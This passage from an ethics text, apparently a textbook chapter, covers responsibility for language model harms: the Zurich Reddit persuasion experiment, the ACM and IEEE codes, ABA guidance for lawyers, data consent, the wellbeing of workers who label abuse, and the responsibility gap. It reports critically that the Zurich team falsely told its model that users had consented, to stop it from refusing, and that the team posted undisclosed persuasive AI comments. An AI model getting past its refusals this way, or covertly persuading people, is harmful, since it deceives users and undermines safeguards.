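| When users found out | During the posting, from the blank posts and the sheer number of posts | After the experiment, from moderators |
| Consequences | Public condemnation, model blocked | Warning to the lead researcher, results unpublished |

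The Zurich team had a better justification than Kilcher. They wanted to measure how well AI can persuade people, partly so that platforms could defend against manipulation, and telling users in advance might have spoiled the test. According to iAfrica, their draft reported that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones.

But the community banned undisclosed AI comments, and users had come to discuss their views with other people. The team also falsely told the model that users had consented and agreed to donate their data, presumably to stop it from refusing. That makes it hard to believe they had overlooked consent.

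Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval but warned the principal investigator. The university later explained that its committee had advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but that this advice wasn't binding. Oakden-Rayner was probably right that no board would have approved GPT-4chan, but the Zurich case suggests that approval alone doesn't protect people.

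### The ACM and IEEE codes

The best-known code of ethics in computing comes from the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society. It applies to all computing professionals, including "influencers" (ACM, 2018), so it covers Kilcher's work as a YouTuber. The IEEE, a society for engineers, last revised its code in 2020. The table lists the most relevant clauses, with an example of how each might apply.

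| Clause | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ACM 1.2 | Avoid harm, including to reputation, and undo or reduce unintended harm | A deployer corrects a false accusation by its chatbot |
| ACM 1.3 | Disclose a system's limitations and potential problems | A developer warns customers that fine-tuning can bring toxicity back |
| ACM 1.4 | Don't discriminate or harass, and provide some way to seek redress | Users can appeal when a filter blocks harmless text about gay people |
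| ACM 2.5 | Take extraordinary care with machine learning, and keep reassessing unpredictable systems or don't deploy them | A deployer repeats its toxicity tests after each model update |
| ACM 2.9 | Consider not building a system if misuse or harm is predictable | Kilcher keeps his bots off /pol/ |
| ACM 3.7 | Monitor systems that become part of society's infrastructure, and help create missing standards | A developer checks how its model behaves in other companies' chatbots |
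| IEEE 1 | Put public safety, health and welfare first, and promptly disclose dangers | An engineer reports that a companion chatbot abuses vulnerable users |
| IEEE 5 | Make honest claims and correct errors | A developer publishes its bad toxicity results too |
| IEEE 7–9 | Don't discriminate, harass, or injure others through false or malicious acts | A user doesn't prompt a chatbot to invent a crime about a colleague |

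ACM 3.7 matters most for models that others build upon. It gives an organisation's leaders more responsibility as society comes to depend on their system, even if other companies run the finished products. ACM 2.9 is harder to apply. It suggests only that not building a system that will be misused "may be" the best option. A stricter reading would rule out releasing any popular language model, since someone will misuse it. The principle weighs heavily against the bots on /pol/, and much less against giving vetted researchers access to the model.

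In several places the codes go beyond the law. Most insults are lawful in the United States, but ACM 1.4 treats harassment and bullying as discrimination. No general US law requires developers to publish their toxicity tests, while ACM 1.3 calls for full disclosure to "the appropriate parties". A company can also avoid liability if the claimant can't prove it was careless, which was one reason OpenAI won the *Walters* defamation case. Under ACM 1.2, those responsible should still repair harm they didn't intend.

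Professional societies have weak means of enforcing their codes of ethics. ACM accepts complaints only about members of the society or its special interest groups, and its penalties include bans from volunteer positions, according to SIGCHI, its group for human–computer interaction. Communications of the ACM reports criticism that the society discloses too little about the violations it finds. The IEEE can censure, suspend or expel a member. These penalties don't stop anyone from working, because in most countries people don't need a licence to build software.

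Without penalties, professional codes of ethics may not influence decisions much. In 2018, Andrew McNamara and colleagues gave 63 students and 105 professional developers a set of ethical dilemmas from software work. Those who had first seen the ACM code made much the same choices as those who hadn't. A brief reminder in a survey is a weak test of the effect of years of professional training, but the result suggests that publishing a code isn't enough.

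### Lawyers as users

Professional users can face stricter rules. In July 2024 the American Bar Association published Formal Opinion 512, its guidance for lawyers who use generative AI. Lawyers don't have to be experts, but they need a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and can't do. They must check its output, and check more when the task is riskier or the tool is less reliable. Managers must set clear policies and supervise staff. Lawyers also need a client's informed consent before they put confidential information into a tool that learns from what users type.

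Suppose a lawyer uses a chatbot to draft a court filing, and the draft falsely states that the opposing party was convicted of fraud. If the lawyer files it, the opponent usually can't sue for defamation, because US law gives broad immunity to statements in court papers that relate to the case. The lawyer still has a professional duty to catch the error before filing or correct it afterwards.

The opinion is only advice, but state courts enforce similar rules and can suspend or disbar lawyers who break them. Judges can also sanction lawyers directly. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm after they submitted cases that ChatGPT had invented and then stood by them. Journalists have a similar ethical duty to check a chatbot's accusation before publishing it, but they generally have no licence that could be revoked.

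Formal Opinion 512 is mainly about accuracy, confidentiality and fees. It offers little guidance on abusive output, beyond a warning that biased training data can lead to discriminatory results.

### Forum members and people they wrote about

People whose posts end up in training data have no contract with the developer and often don't know their posts were used. Under principle 1.6 of the ACM Code of Ethics, professionals shouldn't reuse personal information for a new purpose without consent. Whether this covers an anonymous insult on 4chan is debatable, but it applies more clearly to the many Reddit posts in which people discuss their health, family or job under a name that others may recognise.

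Even if posts were public, as developers can point out, their writers may not have expected them to become training data. In a 2018 survey by Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes, most of the Twitter users questioned thought researchers should need consent to use tweets. The team behind the Zurich experiment went further by writing some of its comments with a model fine-tuned on successful arguments from r/ChangeMyView, so members' own words helped a machine persuade other members.

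Asking every writer for consent isn't feasible with trillions of tokens of text, but a developer can honour opt-outs, leave out posts that their writers have deleted, and remove private people's names. Removing names also helps people who never posted anything, such as a teacher falsely accused of theft in a forum post. The writer's consent to the use of that post wouldn't help the teacher.

### Workers who label abuse

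Toxicity classifiers learn from examples that people have to read and label. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had hired the outsourcing company Sama, whose workers in Kenya labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, and the workers took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52 an hour. Sama replied that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax and that OpenAI's payment also covered other costs, such as supervisors and infrastructure.

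Workers told Time that they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or one every two to four minutes. Sama put the number at 70. All four workers interviewed said the job had left them mentally scarred, and one described recurring visions of a scene of child abuse. They also said counselling was rare and unhelpful, which Sama disputed.

Four interviews can't establish how common such harm is. There is more medical evidence about people who moderated Facebook posts for Sama. In 2024 the Guardian reported that a Kenyan psychiatrist had assessed 144 of them and found severe post-traumatic stress disorder in about four fifths. They were suing Meta and Sama, so they weren't a random sample. They had also seen images and videos, which may be more distressing than text.

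Under ACM 3.3, leaders should consider the psychological well-being of "all workers", and a developer can't fairly avoid that duty by outsourcing the labelling. It can limit workers' daily exposure to toxic text, let them refuse certain material, and pay for independent counselling. Having a language model label most of the text would also reduce exposure, but people would still have to check some of it because models make systematic mistakes.

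### Is anyone responsible for what a learning system does?

Some philosophers think that a harmful output can be nobody's fault. Andreas Matthias called this the responsibility gap in 2004. Applied to a chatbot, the argument is:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they could foresee it and had enough control to prevent it.
2. Nobody can foresee or fully control what a learning system will write in a particular conversation.
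3. The system isn't a moral agent, so it can't be responsible itself.
4. Therefore nobody is responsible for some of the harm it causes.

The main reply is that people can be responsible for taking a risk without knowing exactly how it will turn out, just as drunk drivers are responsible without knowing whom they will hit. Suppose the shoe shop whose chatbot called Ana a thief had tested 10,000 refund requests and seen no false accusations. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, or 300 accusations in a million conversations. The shop could therefore have known that some customers might be falsely accused, even if it couldn't have known that Ana would be one of them.

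This reply works well when someone has been careless. GPT-4chan hardly raises the problem, because Kilcher wanted the model to write like /pol/. The reply works less well if the shop tested thoroughly and blocked statements about crimes, but the chatbot still accused Ana in a new way. Blaming the shop would then seem unfair. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that there are several kinds of responsibility, including blame for a wrong, a duty to explain what happened, and a duty to prevent future harm. A blameless shop can still owe Ana an explanation, a correction and perhaps compensation.

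Responsibility is also hard to assign when hundreds of people each made a small, reasonable decision about the data, training or settings. Large organisations have long had this problem with other products. Before releasing a model, a company can reduce the problem by naming one person who has the authority to delay the release and must answer for the decision to go ahead.
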